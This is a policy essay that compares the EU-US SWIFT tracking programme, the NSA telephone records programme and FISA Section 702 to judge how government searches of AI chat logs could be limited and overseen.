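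Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages from its US servers. It did not need a warrant, because *Miller* had left bank records without constitutional protection. SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the US, so an order served in the US also covered payments between two European banks. The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the secret programme in June 2006.

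The US Treasury lost some of the SWIFT data it had been receiving when SWIFT reorganised its servers at the start of 2010, because a significant volume was no longer held in the US (European Commission, 2010). EU governments had agreed an interim deal to continue the transfers, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010. One of the Parliament's demands, according to A-Team Insight's *Draft Agreement for EU-US Data Sharing on the Table*, was that Europeans have the same access to the courts as they had for data held inside the EU, including compensation for illegal processing.

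On 28 June the two sides signed a replacement, the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010), which took effect on 1 August. Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each American demand, and an official appointed by the European Commission could block searches in Washington. The Parliament also secured a promise that the EU would build its own system to analyse the data on its own territory. Bulk transfers would then end, and the EU would send the Americans only what concerned a specific terrorist trail. A-Team Insight called this promise the key to the deal.

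The bulk transfers have not ended. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) announced another study of an EU system that should be in place by 2030. The system's stated purpose is to cover transactions that European tracking misses, such as crypto transfers and payments within the EU. Bulk transfer of AI logs, if accepted as a temporary measure, is likely to last too.

### From a request to a search

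About once a month, the Treasury asks SWIFT for four weeks of messages, selected by message type and region. The Treasury mentions some terrorist suspects to justify the request, but the request covers everyone who made that kind of payment in those places. The Treasury takes 17% of SWIFT's message types, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). Treasury analysts write the justification, Treasury lawyers review it, and the director of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, gives final approval.

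Europol receives a copy of the Treasury's request to SWIFT. Article 4 of the agreement requires Europol to check that the request explains why the data is necessary and is as narrow as possible, which usually takes a day or two. Once Europol confirms the request, SWIFT must deliver the messages directly to the Treasury, and Europol never sees them.

The Treasury keeps the messages in a secure facility, in a database with no connection to any other. To search it, an analyst must already have information giving reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing. The software will not run a search until the analyst has entered that link. The agreement also bans data mining and automated profiling.

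Suppose French police find the Istanbul man's account number on the phone of a known bomb-maker. An analyst could enter that connection and search for payments to the account. The results would include the woman in Lyon, whom nobody had suspected and who may only have been paying for a carpet. The analyst could not search for everyone in France who had sent about €2,000 to Turkey that month.

Independent overseers check that analysts follow this rule. They work at the Treasury and hold US security clearances, but SWIFT and the European Commission appoint them. They can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification and block a search they consider too broad. The system also logs who searched, when, for what and why, and aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 results. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished their checks.

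### How long the Treasury keeps the data

The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them if no analyst has opened them. It has missed this deadline at least twice. In October 2018 it discovered old data that staff had left on a piece of hardware the year before, and in September 2020 it found another copy left over from a storage migration. Analysts could not search either copy, and the Treasury reported both to SWIFT's auditors and deleted them. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2019) describes the first as a "one-time incident", and the next review team used the same phrase about the second three years later.

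The messages that analysts do open pose a larger problem. The agreement treats them as "extracted" data, which the Treasury may keep for as long as an investigation or prosecution needs it. Analysts close most of these messages within seconds after seeing nothing of interest, but the messages still count as extracted, and the 2022 review team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them. The Treasury was working on software that would return them to the five-year pool.

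The woman in Lyon might therefore stay in the Treasury's records longer than her neighbours because an analyst looked at her payment and decided it did not matter. AI logs would have the same problem on a larger scale, since most flags are false. Anthropic already keeps flagged chats much longer than ordinary API traffic. Any agency that receives flagged chats should have to delete the ones it dismisses sooner than the rest.

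### Europol's check on bulk transfer

Until 2017, a group of national data protection officials called the Europol Joint Supervisory Body (JSB) inspected Europol's part of the programme. In its first report, in March 2011, the JSB found that the American requests were too abstract to check properly, although Europol had approved every one. Europol then asked for more information in writing. The supporting documents grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, according to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012).

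The Europol Joint Supervisory Body's *Europol JSB Inspection of the Implementation of the TFTP Agreement* (2015) examined every request since November 2012. It found Europol's procedures sufficient, apart from some outdated material in the justifications, but concluded that there was still "a massive, regular, data transfer from the EU to the US". It saw a clear tension between the duty to keep requests narrow and the nature of the programme. The inspection took place at Europol, so the inspectors could read the requests and the leads that came back, but they could not check the searches in Washington.

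The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, has since taken over this supervision. In February 2019 its inspectors read the six most recent requests and interviewed the staff who had verified them. The EDPS (2019) praised Europol's attention to detail but found that it lacked some of the information it needed. The Treasury justifies its requests with a yearly analysis of which message types and countries have proved useful, but Europol had never seen this analysis and relied on the Treasury's account of it. Each month's request also repeated most of the previous one without marking the changes, so a reader could easily miss something new in well over a hundred pages.

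The EDPS also found that nobody compared the request Europol received with the one SWIFT received. If the two had differed, Europol could have approved one demand while SWIFT answered another. The inspectors said the system relied on the Treasury being honest and making no mistakes, but they did not allege that the requests had ever differed. A system for checking requests for AI logs could easily avoid this problem by having the provider accept only a copy sent by the checking body.

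Europol has never rejected a request, but this alone does not prove that its check is useless, because the power to refuse may be enough to get requests changed. Europol asked for more information three times in 2011 and 2012, and the Treasury has generally accepted its suggestions for making the requests clearer. The Treasury has also narrowed its demands several times after its own reviews. The latest review, covering 2019 and 2020, recommended dropping two message types and three countries or territories, and adding three others.

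Europol has a reason to approve requests, though. It receives almost half of the leads from all TFTP searches, and it encourages national police forces to use the programme more. The European Commission's reviewers have repeatedly asked it to keep this cooperation separate from its checking role. In its 2012 review, the Commission defended the choice of a police agency, arguing that judging how narrow a request can be requires knowledge of terrorism. That is a reasonable ground for choosing Europol, but the Commission added that no monitoring body should replace Europol's decision with its own less informed one. This leaves two bodies that both benefit from more data to decide how much crosses the Atlantic.

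The Treasury keeps the amount of data it receives secret, arguing that terrorists could use the volumes to work out which kinds of payment to avoid. Even the European reviewers, who sign non-disclosure agreements backed by criminal penalties, report only a trend. Between December 2018 and November 2021, the number of messages handed over rose slightly, mainly because banks sent more messages of the types the Treasury collects. Over the same period, the Treasury ran about a quarter fewer searches per month than in the previous three years, partly because of the pandemic. The size of the transfer depended more on banks' use of SWIFT than on the analysts' need for data.

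### The overseers' check on searches

The overseers have used their power to refuse. The two most recent joint reviews by European and American officials give the following figures.

| | January 2016 – November 2018 | December 2018 – November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for data | 35 | 33 |
| Requests Europol rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Searches by analysts | 39,020 | 29,807 |
| Searches the overseers queried | 645 | 697 |
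| Searches the overseers blocked | 53 | 114 |
| Leads sent in answer to European requests | 70,991 | 47,845 |
| Leads the US sent to Europe unprompted | 11,361 | 10,884 |

The overseers blocked about one search in 740 in the first period and one in 260 in the second, in each case because the search terms were too broad. In total they stopped 167 searches in six years, while Europol did not stop any requests. The increase in the rate could mean that analysts had become less careful or that the overseers had become stricter. The low rate is also hard to interpret, although analysts who know that somebody will read every search have a reason to word it properly.

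The same rule applies to European police, who can ask the Treasury to search on their behalf. Of the 508 European requests in the second period, the Treasury did not process 44, which lacked enough evidence of a link to terrorism.

The European overseer has not always been able to do the whole job. In 2012 he could not see some of the data because he lacked US clearance. His successor waited for clearance between 2016 and 2018, and for part of that time only SWIFT's overseer watched searches live. The successor later reviewed the searches he had missed, but any harm from a bad search would already have occurred by then. A foreign overseer should therefore have full clearance before the searches begin.

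### What the joint reviewers could see

The joint reviews are the main public evidence that the search controls work, but the early reviews tested those controls only lightly. In 2012 the reviewers visited the Treasury, questioned staff and watched analysts run searches on screen, but they did not check any log files. They concluded, largely from what the Treasury had shown them, that the safeguards worked as intended.

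The 2022 team had access to the logs of every search in the period it reviewed. It picked 20 at random from almost 30,000 and found no breaches, although the Treasury withheld some details because of current investigations. Even if one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have contained no breaches about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one breach if 1% of searches broke the rules, the team would have needed to check about 300. Checking that many would take a small team a few weeks, which is not much for a programme of this size.

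The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, reached a similar verdict. In November 2020 it finished examining the TFTP's record from January 2016 to November 2018, having read documents and taken briefings from Treasury officials. Its chairman called the programme "thoughtfully designed" and said that it provided significant value and appropriately protected privacy. The board also made four recommendations, including that the Treasury give analysts consolidated written guidance. In 2022 the European reviewers were still suggesting written guidance on handling printed search results.

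Complaints from the public add almost nothing to this record. Europeans can ask through their national data protection authority whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but they cannot find out whether it holds their data. The Treasury received no such requests between December 2018 and November 2021, and by the 2022 review nobody had ever sought redress in the US under the agreement. The woman in Lyon would have no reason to complain about a search she did not know about. Parliament fought hard for these rights in 2010, but they are a poor substitute for overseers who can see the searches, because they depend on people knowing about searches that are kept secret.

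The two sides agreed to hold the next joint review in early 2024, but neither appears to have published one. The public record of the programme's searches therefore ends in November 2021, five years ago, although the programme is still running.

### What a lead is worth

Officials often cite the number of leads as evidence of the programme's value. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* quotes the Commission's figure of more than 58,000 for 2019 to 2021, which it says enabled member states to advance investigations. Including leads that the US sent unprompted, the total fell from about 82,000 in 2016 to 2018 to about 59,000 in 2019 to 2021. Comparing the Commission's figure with the 70,991 given for the earlier period understates this fall, because the 70,991 left out the unprompted leads.

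The Treasury defines a lead as a summary of one financial transaction, found by a search, that is relevant to a counterterrorism investigation. If a suspect's brother sends him money every month, three years of payments can produce 36 leads about two people. One American report contained 507 leads. In the second period, European requests produced 47,845 leads in 262 replies, more than 180 per reply on average. Another 202 searches found nothing, which can also help the police because it may mean that a suspect is avoiding banks.

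Some leads concern the wrong person. The Europol Joint Supervisory Body warned that people write compound surnames in different ways, so Europol and national police have to verify each match. Even when a match is correct, the payment may be innocent. The agreement allows the authorities to use TFTP data for leads but not as evidence in a criminal trial. Investigators therefore have to find usable evidence elsewhere, and the Treasury says it cannot track how often they succeed.

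It also hears little about which leads helped. Europol passed on feedback about significant leads for only 15 of the 262 replies. Member states may have found many of the others useful without reporting it, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures.

The published examples are more informative than the totals. TFTP data helped investigators after the 2017 attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku and the later attack in Vienna, and helped trace the networks that paid for fighters to travel to Syria. The European Commission considers the programme a key instrument against terrorism, and its reviewers have seen secret cases, some of which quite possibly involved attacks that the police prevented. But the best public evidence is about reconstructing networks around known suspects, often after an attack, while the main purpose of searching AI logs would be to find an unknown person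 beforehand.

An agency that searched AI logs would also be tempted to report whatever it could count. A single dangerous user might write 200 worrying messages, and the agency could call each one a lead. A more honest report would count the people investigated, how many of them were harmless, and the cases in which the police learned something new from the log.

### Applying the same rules to AI logs

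Bulk transfer would be harder to limit for chats than for payments. Banks label every SWIFT message with a type, so the Treasury can leave out 83% of the types before it receives anything. Chats have no comparable labels. A provider could select them by country, date or product, but a person planning an attack may use the same app as everyone else. The provider could send only the chats its classifiers had flagged, but nearly all of those would probably come from harmless people. Ten years of effort could not make the transfers of labelled payment messages small, so a similar rule has little chance of working for free text.

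The best part of the TFTP is its rule that every search must start from an existing lead. The rule gives overseers something definite to check, since each search has a subject and a reason for suspecting that subject. But it conflicts with the main reason for searching AI logs, which is to find unknown attackers by what they do. An analyst could not search for everyone who had asked how to grow a dangerous virus and then how to buy equipment without attracting attention, because the agreement bans pattern searches. The TFTP's automatic cut-off would probably stop that search too, since the classifier in the earlier estimate of false alarms flagged about 10,090 accounts, just over the limit of 10,000 results.

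Payment searches can still uncover unknown people because a payment has two parties. A search on the man in Istanbul leads to the woman in Lyon and everyone else who has paid him. A chat usually involves one person and a model, so a search on a known suspect mostly returns the suspect's own words. Exceptions include shared accounts and accounts that resell access. In most cases, though, the police could get the same record with a warrant for a named account, and nobody else's chats would have to leave the provider. With the existing-lead rule in place, bulk transfer therefore achieves very little that a warrant would not.

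A government could drop the rule and rely on the overseers alone to approve pattern searches. This is the only version of the TFTP that could find a careful stranger, but the overseers' record does not show that they could judge such searches. In the most recent period they checked about 40 searches per working day, and for each one they could ask whether the analyst had good reason to suspect the subject. A pattern search has no subject, so they would have to ask how many harmless people the pattern would catch, and they could not answer that without a test on real logs. They would at least need the power to refuse any untested pattern.

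Prompts also reveal more than payments do. A payment can show that someone gave money to a mosque or paid a clinic, which is already sensitive, but it seldom shows why. A chat may contain the person's reasons and doubts, and several drafts of a letter to a husband. A Treasury analyst can dismiss an irrelevant payment in seconds, whereas someone deciding whether a story about a shooting is fiction may have to read pages of it. The agreement lists the number of messages accessed as something reviews should examine, but the reviews report the number of searches instead, partly because analysts barely look at most messages. For chats, an agency should have to publish the number of conversations its staff opened, because much of the harm occurs when staff open them.

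The rule also depends on what counts as terrorism. The agreement has its own definition, based on violent or dangerous acts and their aims, which gives some protection against a change of policy in Washington. But US priorities have changed a good deal. The Treasury's evaluation for 2019 and 2020 recommended collecting data from three more places because of the threat from racially or ethnically motivated extremists. Holmer (2026), in *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, points out that the US strategy of May 2026 left out that category and named Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, as a core terrorist threat. *Challenge for EU/UK banks as US targets assets* (AML Intelligence, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary said in July that the Treasury would target the finances of radical left and Islamic charities, using units that include OFAC, the office that approves the requests to SWIFT.

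There is no public evidence that these changes have affected TFTP searches, and the overseers could block a search that did not meet the agreement's definition. But no review has been published since 2022, so Europeans cannot tell whether the overseers have had to do this. The term "dangerous misuse of AI" would be even easier to broaden. A law on AI logs should therefore list specific acts, such as making a biological weapon, and require the legislature to vote on any addition.

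Foreign governments may be able to enforce such limits better than individual users can. The European Parliament got Europol's check and a European overseer only because SWIFT had moved much of its data out of American reach. Later European court rulings on data transfers have given the EU some more leverage. Most large AI providers are American, and a foreign parliament would have less leverage if those companies kept its citizens' chats on US servers.

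The overseers, at least, could do their job even if the Treasury did not hold the data. If an AI provider ran the searches on its own systems, overseers there could read the reason for each search and block it before any results left the company. SWIFT's overseers already work for the company whose data they protect, and a provider that depends on its customers' trust has some reason to choose strict overseers.

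## Controlling searches: the record of US foreign intelligence collection

Between 2015 and 2019, the US tried to improve on bulk transfer of telephone records by leaving them with the companies that created them, but the attempt failed. Another US programme, begun in 2008, collects foreigners' messages from US companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). US agencies have published years of figures on how often they searched those messages and how often they broke the rules, so the programme offers unusually good evidence on how to control searches of AI logs.

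### Telephone records before and after 2015

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of a large share of the phone calls made in the US, at first on the president's authority and from 2006 under secret court orders. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the time and length of the call, but not what was said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked classified documents to journalists.

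Analysts had to start each search of the records from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism. But the results also covered that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 contacts, one search would return about 427,000 numbers (75 + 75² + 75³). The SWIFT programme also requires a lead, but its rule protects people much better because a search stops at the suspect's own payments.

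In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reported that it could not find one case involving a threat to the US in which the NSA's bulk phone records programme had clearly changed the result of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members wanted to end the programme. The other two considered it lawful and would have kept it with tighter limits.

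Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and a judge had to approve each starting number. The companies then searched their own systems and sent the NSA the call records for that number and its direct contacts.

In 2018 the NSA had court orders for only 11 targets, but phone companies still sent it about 434 million call records, involving some 19 million phone numbers. The total for call records counts some calls more than once, but a single busy call centre among a target's contacts could bring in the numbers of thousands of strangers.

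In mid-2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the new system. Some of the companies' answers had included wrong numbers, which the NSA then used to request the records of people it had no authority to investigate. It could not separate these records from the lawful ones. A similar fault appeared that autumn, and the agency stopped using the system in early 2019.

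The PCLOB reported in 2020 that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI did not already have. One led agents to look into a person, but they took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The board found no deliberate abuse. Although the NSA had already abandoned the system, the administration asked Congress to renew the power permanently. Congress let it expire in March 2020.

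Leaving the records with the phone companies probably did not cause the low yield, since the NSA had found almost nothing useful when it held all the records itself. The over-collection is more relevant to AI logs. Nobody checked the companies' answers before the NSA acted on them, and the search rule automatically added people whom nobody suspected. Before any results leave an AI company, the company should count the accounts that a search would return, and an overseer should check a sample of them. A rule that also returned everyone with similar chats would repeat the NSA's mistake of including people whom nobody suspected.

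### How Section 702 works

Suppose the NSA suspects a chemist in Damascus of buying parts for chemical weapons. He uses an American email service, and one of the people he writes to is a supplier in Ohio.

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the categories of information they want and the rules for handling it. The court, which consists of 11 federal judges and meets in secret, has approved four categories: foreign governments, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The judges do not approve individual targets, who are named later.

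The court sometimes refuses requests, unlike Europol in the SWIFT programme. In February 2025 it rejected the application to collect information on drugs because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans well enough. It approved a revised version in April.

Once the court has approved a category, the government can send a company a directive, a written order to help with the collection. The company can challenge the directive before the court, which can hold the company in contempt if it refuses to obey.

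An NSA analyst then has to explain in writing why the chemist is probably a foreigner abroad and why he is likely to have information in an approved category. If the explanation is good enough, the NSA starts collecting from his email address. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence puts the programme's targets at about 350,000 in 2025, up from about 269,000 in 2023. Justice Department lawyers review each targeting decision afterwards.

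PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts the NSA's compliance with its targeting rules at no less than 99.82% between June 2021 and November 2024. This figure measures how often analysts followed the rules, not how many targets turned out to be connected to weapons, terrorism or the other categories.

The NSA collects the Ohio supplier's emails to the chemist with the chemist's other emails, although it could not lawfully target the supplier. Agencies call this incidental collection, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects. Under minimisation rules, if the NSA writes a report about the chemist, it normally replaces the supplier's name with a phrase such as "a US person". Other agencies can ask for the name if they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities on request in 2025, almost twice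 as many as in 2024. The increase was mainly due to one report on foreign hackers who had attacked US infrastructure.

The most disputed step comes later, when the FBI searches messages that the government has already collected. An agent who receives a tip about the supplier can search them for the supplier's email address. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and word the search narrowly. No judge has to approve it. The FBI can search only messages from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets.

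American courts disagree about whether such a search needs a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a 2019 appeals court opinion that supported a warrant requirement and a December 2024 ruling by a federal judge in the same case. The surveillance court has rejected such a requirement.

### Whether AI providers fall under the law

Section 702 applies to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that includes both types of company covered by the Stored Communications Act. If Pfefferkorn is right that AI providers belong to at least one of those types, the government could send them directives even before Congress widened the definition in 2024.

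The 2024 law extended coverage to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. An AI company runs servers that receive and store people's words, so it easily fits the new wording.

The Justice Department promised Congress in a letter that it would use the new category only for one type of company, which a court ruled in 2022 was outside the old definition. Press reports said these companies were data centres. The department told the PCLOB that it is keeping the promise, but that commitment does not bind a later administration. Directives are secret, and there is no public evidence that an AI provider has received one. Anyone designing new access to AI logs should still assume that Section 702 already covers some of those logs.

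If the chemist also used an American chatbot, the NSA could probably obtain his prompts and the model's answers by targeting his account. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) describes the law as covering foreigners' communications "and other personal information", so his prompts might be covered even if they don't count as communications. Zero data retention might not protect him either, because a directive can require a company to help with future collection, and the provider could have to copy his prompts as they arrived.

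Under Section 702, an NSA analyst needs an account or address that belongs to a particular target, so the agency cannot search everyone's prompts for a phrase. The NSA used to collect some messages that only mentioned a target's address, but it stopped in 2017, and Congress banned the practice outright in 2024. An agency can therefore use Section 702 to investigate a foreign laboratory it already suspects, but not to find an unknown person by what he asks. A teenager abroad who planned a school shooting with no link to terrorism or a foreign government would not fit any of the four categories.

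AI logs would also make it harder to avoid targeting Americans. Before collecting from an account, the NSA must conclude that all its known users are foreigners abroad. If an account resells access, an analyst might not know that some of its customers are American. An AI agent connected to the chemist's email could also add the supplier's messages to the log.

Existing law thus protects foreign users of American chatbots from US agencies much less than it protects Americans. A 2022 executive order adds some safeguards for foreigners, but the warrant rule now before Congress would cover only searches for Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site, concludes that foreign users would gain nothing from the rule.

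### The FBI's improper searches

For years, FBI agents could search Section 702 messages without intending to, because their software searched several collections at once and included these messages unless the agent opted out. According to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches in March 2017 as part of security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings.

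The problem peaked in late 2020 and early 2021. According to the same article, more than 278,000 searches broke the FBI's own standard. One incident in a 2022 court opinion was a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers concluded that only eight of the names and other identifiers had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

The FBI began changing its software and rules in mid-2021, and Congress wrote most of the changes into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. CyberScoop counts 56 changes in that law. Searches for Americans fell steeply.

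| Period | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Agents must opt in to search Section 702 data; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval needed for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reason needed before each search; lawyers approve all batches |
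| 2024 | 5,518 | Law requires approval before each search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The fall in 2021 exaggerates the effect of the new default. Almost all the searches in the first half of the year came from a few large batches that one user ran to find possible victims of Russian hackers. The FBI also changed its counting method. Since 2022 it has counted each search term once, however often agents used it, and each reporting year has run from December to November. The drop from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 is more informative because the method stayed the same.

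Agents have also made fewer mistakes. Justice Department lawyers checked every search from April 2024 to April 2025 that the FBI had identified as a search for an American, and found that 98.66% complied with the rules. At the current rate of searching, that would mean 75 to 100 noncompliant searches a year. About half of the failures were procedural, since 99.3% of the searches had a good enough reason. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) concluded that the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier seemed to have ended.

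### The searches nobody counted

The 98.66% covers only what the FBI's software recorded as a search. Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had included a filter that let agents narrow search results to the messages of a particular participant. The system did not require agents to give a reason or get approval before using the filter, and it did not record the use.

Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a new search. The FBI switched it off, rebuilt it to record each use and prompt agents with the standard questions, and switched it on again. Nobody can find out how often agents used the old version to look up Americans. The PCLOB staff considered the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. The filter could still affect privacy, because an agent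 with 5,000 results might never have read the Ohio supplier's emails without it.

A secret court opinion from 17 March 2026 suggests the problem was wider than one FBI system. The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times report about official talking points, says the court ordered intelligence agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, told colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The committee's leaders asked for its release by 15 May, and the administration refused.

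The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review such an opinion for release. That period ended in mid-September, but the opinion was still unpublished in early December, though Wyden has read it. The talking points may describe a technical fault that the agencies are fixing, or they may omit the worst of the judges' findings. The PCLOB staff report of 2 April assesses the rules that the court approved in 2025, so its favourable verdict does not settle which is true.

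A law on AI logs should define a search by what the official sees. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a thousand chats and mention anyone who seems angry, the model has searched them all and the analyst has learned about particular people. The system should record this as a search and apply the same rules as for a search by name.

### Approval, written reasons and audit

Batch searches provide the clearest evidence that approval works. A batch lets an agent search for many people at once with a single justification, such as every number in a captured terrorist's phone. Between 2019 and 2021, Justice Department lawyers found tens of thousands of faulty searches that came from batches. Since September 2023, when FBI lawyers began approving every batch, reviewers have found only a few faulty searches. The number of searches in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, so the improvement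 did not come from agents giving up batch searches.

The effect of the other rules is harder to separate. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring agents to write down a reason before every search for an American. Congress made approval compulsory seven months later, and the 2024 total reflects both changes. Before the FBI's change, agents could search first and had to write down a reason only if they wanted to read the results. Writing the reason first makes agents consider whether they have one. It also lets auditors compare the search with a reason that the agent could not have adjusted to fit the results.

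Congress lets either a supervisor or a lawyer approve most searches, but the FBI has used lawyers. It considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve them, but dropped the idea for now. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted the improvement under lawyers' approval and the FBI's history of mistakes. An agent's own supervisor may want the same results as the agent, so an agency searching AI logs should have someone outside the investigation make the decision.

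Requiring approval also makes it practical to audit every search. The FBI had only seven internal auditors, who each week checked every search for an American. At the 2025 rate, each auditor had about 20 searches a week to check. At the 2022 rate, each would have had more than 300, and the auditors would have had to go back to checking samples. Justice Department lawyers then check every search again, so three people look at each one, including the approver.

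The Justice Department suggested that these controls may lead agents to avoid justified searches, because the form is long, audits are frequent and a simple mistake could lead to discipline. It has also heard that some agents read through the messages by hand instead of searching them, which would be slow and could expose more private messages than a search would. Nobody has measured these effects properly, so an agency that searched AI logs should record how long each approval takes and how often officials abandon a request. It should also let officials search without prior approval when someone's life is in danger, as the FBI does.

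Internal approval offers less protection against an agency's own leaders. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches on political figures and the media. FBI searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that the increase reflected operational need and growing familiarity with the rules, but it had not formally studied the reasons. There is no evidence that the searches were improper, but a reader cannot tell from the statistics whether the FBI was investigating politicians or protecting them from foreign hackers.

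### The value of the programme

The government has much stronger evidence that Section 702 is useful than it ever had for the telephone records. The PCLOB staff describe a planned attack on a high-profile concert in Europe. Section 702 messages helped to identify the plotters, and foreign police prevented the attack by arresting them. In another case, the FBI learned that Chinese hackers were attacking a US transport hub and warned its operators. The FBI also discovered that Iranian hackers had researched a former senior American official, in time to warn the person.

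Some of the cases involve the disputed searches for Americans. In 2023, an American had picked out infrastructure sites inside the US and was possibly about to attack. The FBI searched for him repeatedly as he moved between messaging services, and disrupted the attack less than a month after first identifying him. More than half of the searches in 2025 concerned people the FBI was investigating, and 786 were mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a victim of hacking.

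The programme is also a large source of routine intelligence. It supplied information for 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 and contributed to 24% of the NSA's reports. The CIA's director credited it with 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, says the programme contributes to 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls it the country's most valuable tool against terrorism and malicious hacking.

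These percentages measure how much the agencies use the programme, not how much they would lose without it. Officials might have learned some of the same things from other sources, and an article can count even if only one sentence in it came from Section 702. The agencies also chose which successes to declassify. But the PCLOB's staff examined classified material too, and the board's members had agreed in 2023 that the programme was valuable, though they disagreed sharply about searches for Americans.

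Section 702 has probably been more useful than the telephone programme because it collects what selected people write. The NSA had records of almost everybody's calls and learned very little from them. This is a reason to obtain the chats of a known foreign suspect rather than collect the logs of all users. Section 702's record is weak evidence that a search for unknown attackers would work, because nearly all of the published successes started from someone the agencies had already chosen to watch.

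### The dispute over a warrant

In September 2023, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) recommended that the surveillance court approve each search for an American. They pointed out that the FBI had run close to five million such searches from 2019 to 2022, and that the government had offered little evidence of their value. For foreign intelligence searches, a judge would have applied the existing test of whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

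The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought court approval would make many useful searches impossible in practice, because agents often search at the start of an investigation, when they have little more than a tip. Williams was the only remaining board member when the staff published their 2026 report. A full board never voted on that report, so it does not show that the board reversed the 2023 majority's view.

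The objection that judges could not cope is weaker now that searches have fallen. At the 2025 rate, judges would receive about 30 requests per working day, compared with almost 480 at the 2022 rate. The objection about early investigations still counts against a rule that requires probable cause, as a normal warrant does. It counts less against the majority's proposal, because agents already need a specific reason to run a search.

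The House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. For AI logs, requiring a judge's approval before officials open an identified citizen's chats would be reasonable, except in emergencies. Chats are at least as private as emails, and most people a search would bring up would be harmless.

### A lapsed law that still operates

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. Congress briefly extended the deadline but could not agree on a longer renewal, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and directives remain valid until they expire, and that companies must still obey them. The court approved the latest certifications in March 2026, so the government can continue collecting until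 17 March 2027.

A court has already upheld a similar arrangement. In 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive after the temporary law that preceded Section 702 had expired. The surveillance court ruled that the directive was still valid and ordered the company to comply. Congress later made the provision for existing directives even clearer, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns to reform the programme.

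The real deadline is therefore next March. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had 606 targets under orders of this kind in 2025, compared with about 350,000 under Section 702. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. The expiry date would have very little effect if a president could replace an expired surveillance law by executive order.

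In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do so through the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, among those pushing for renewal. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge he had never felt so close to getting them.

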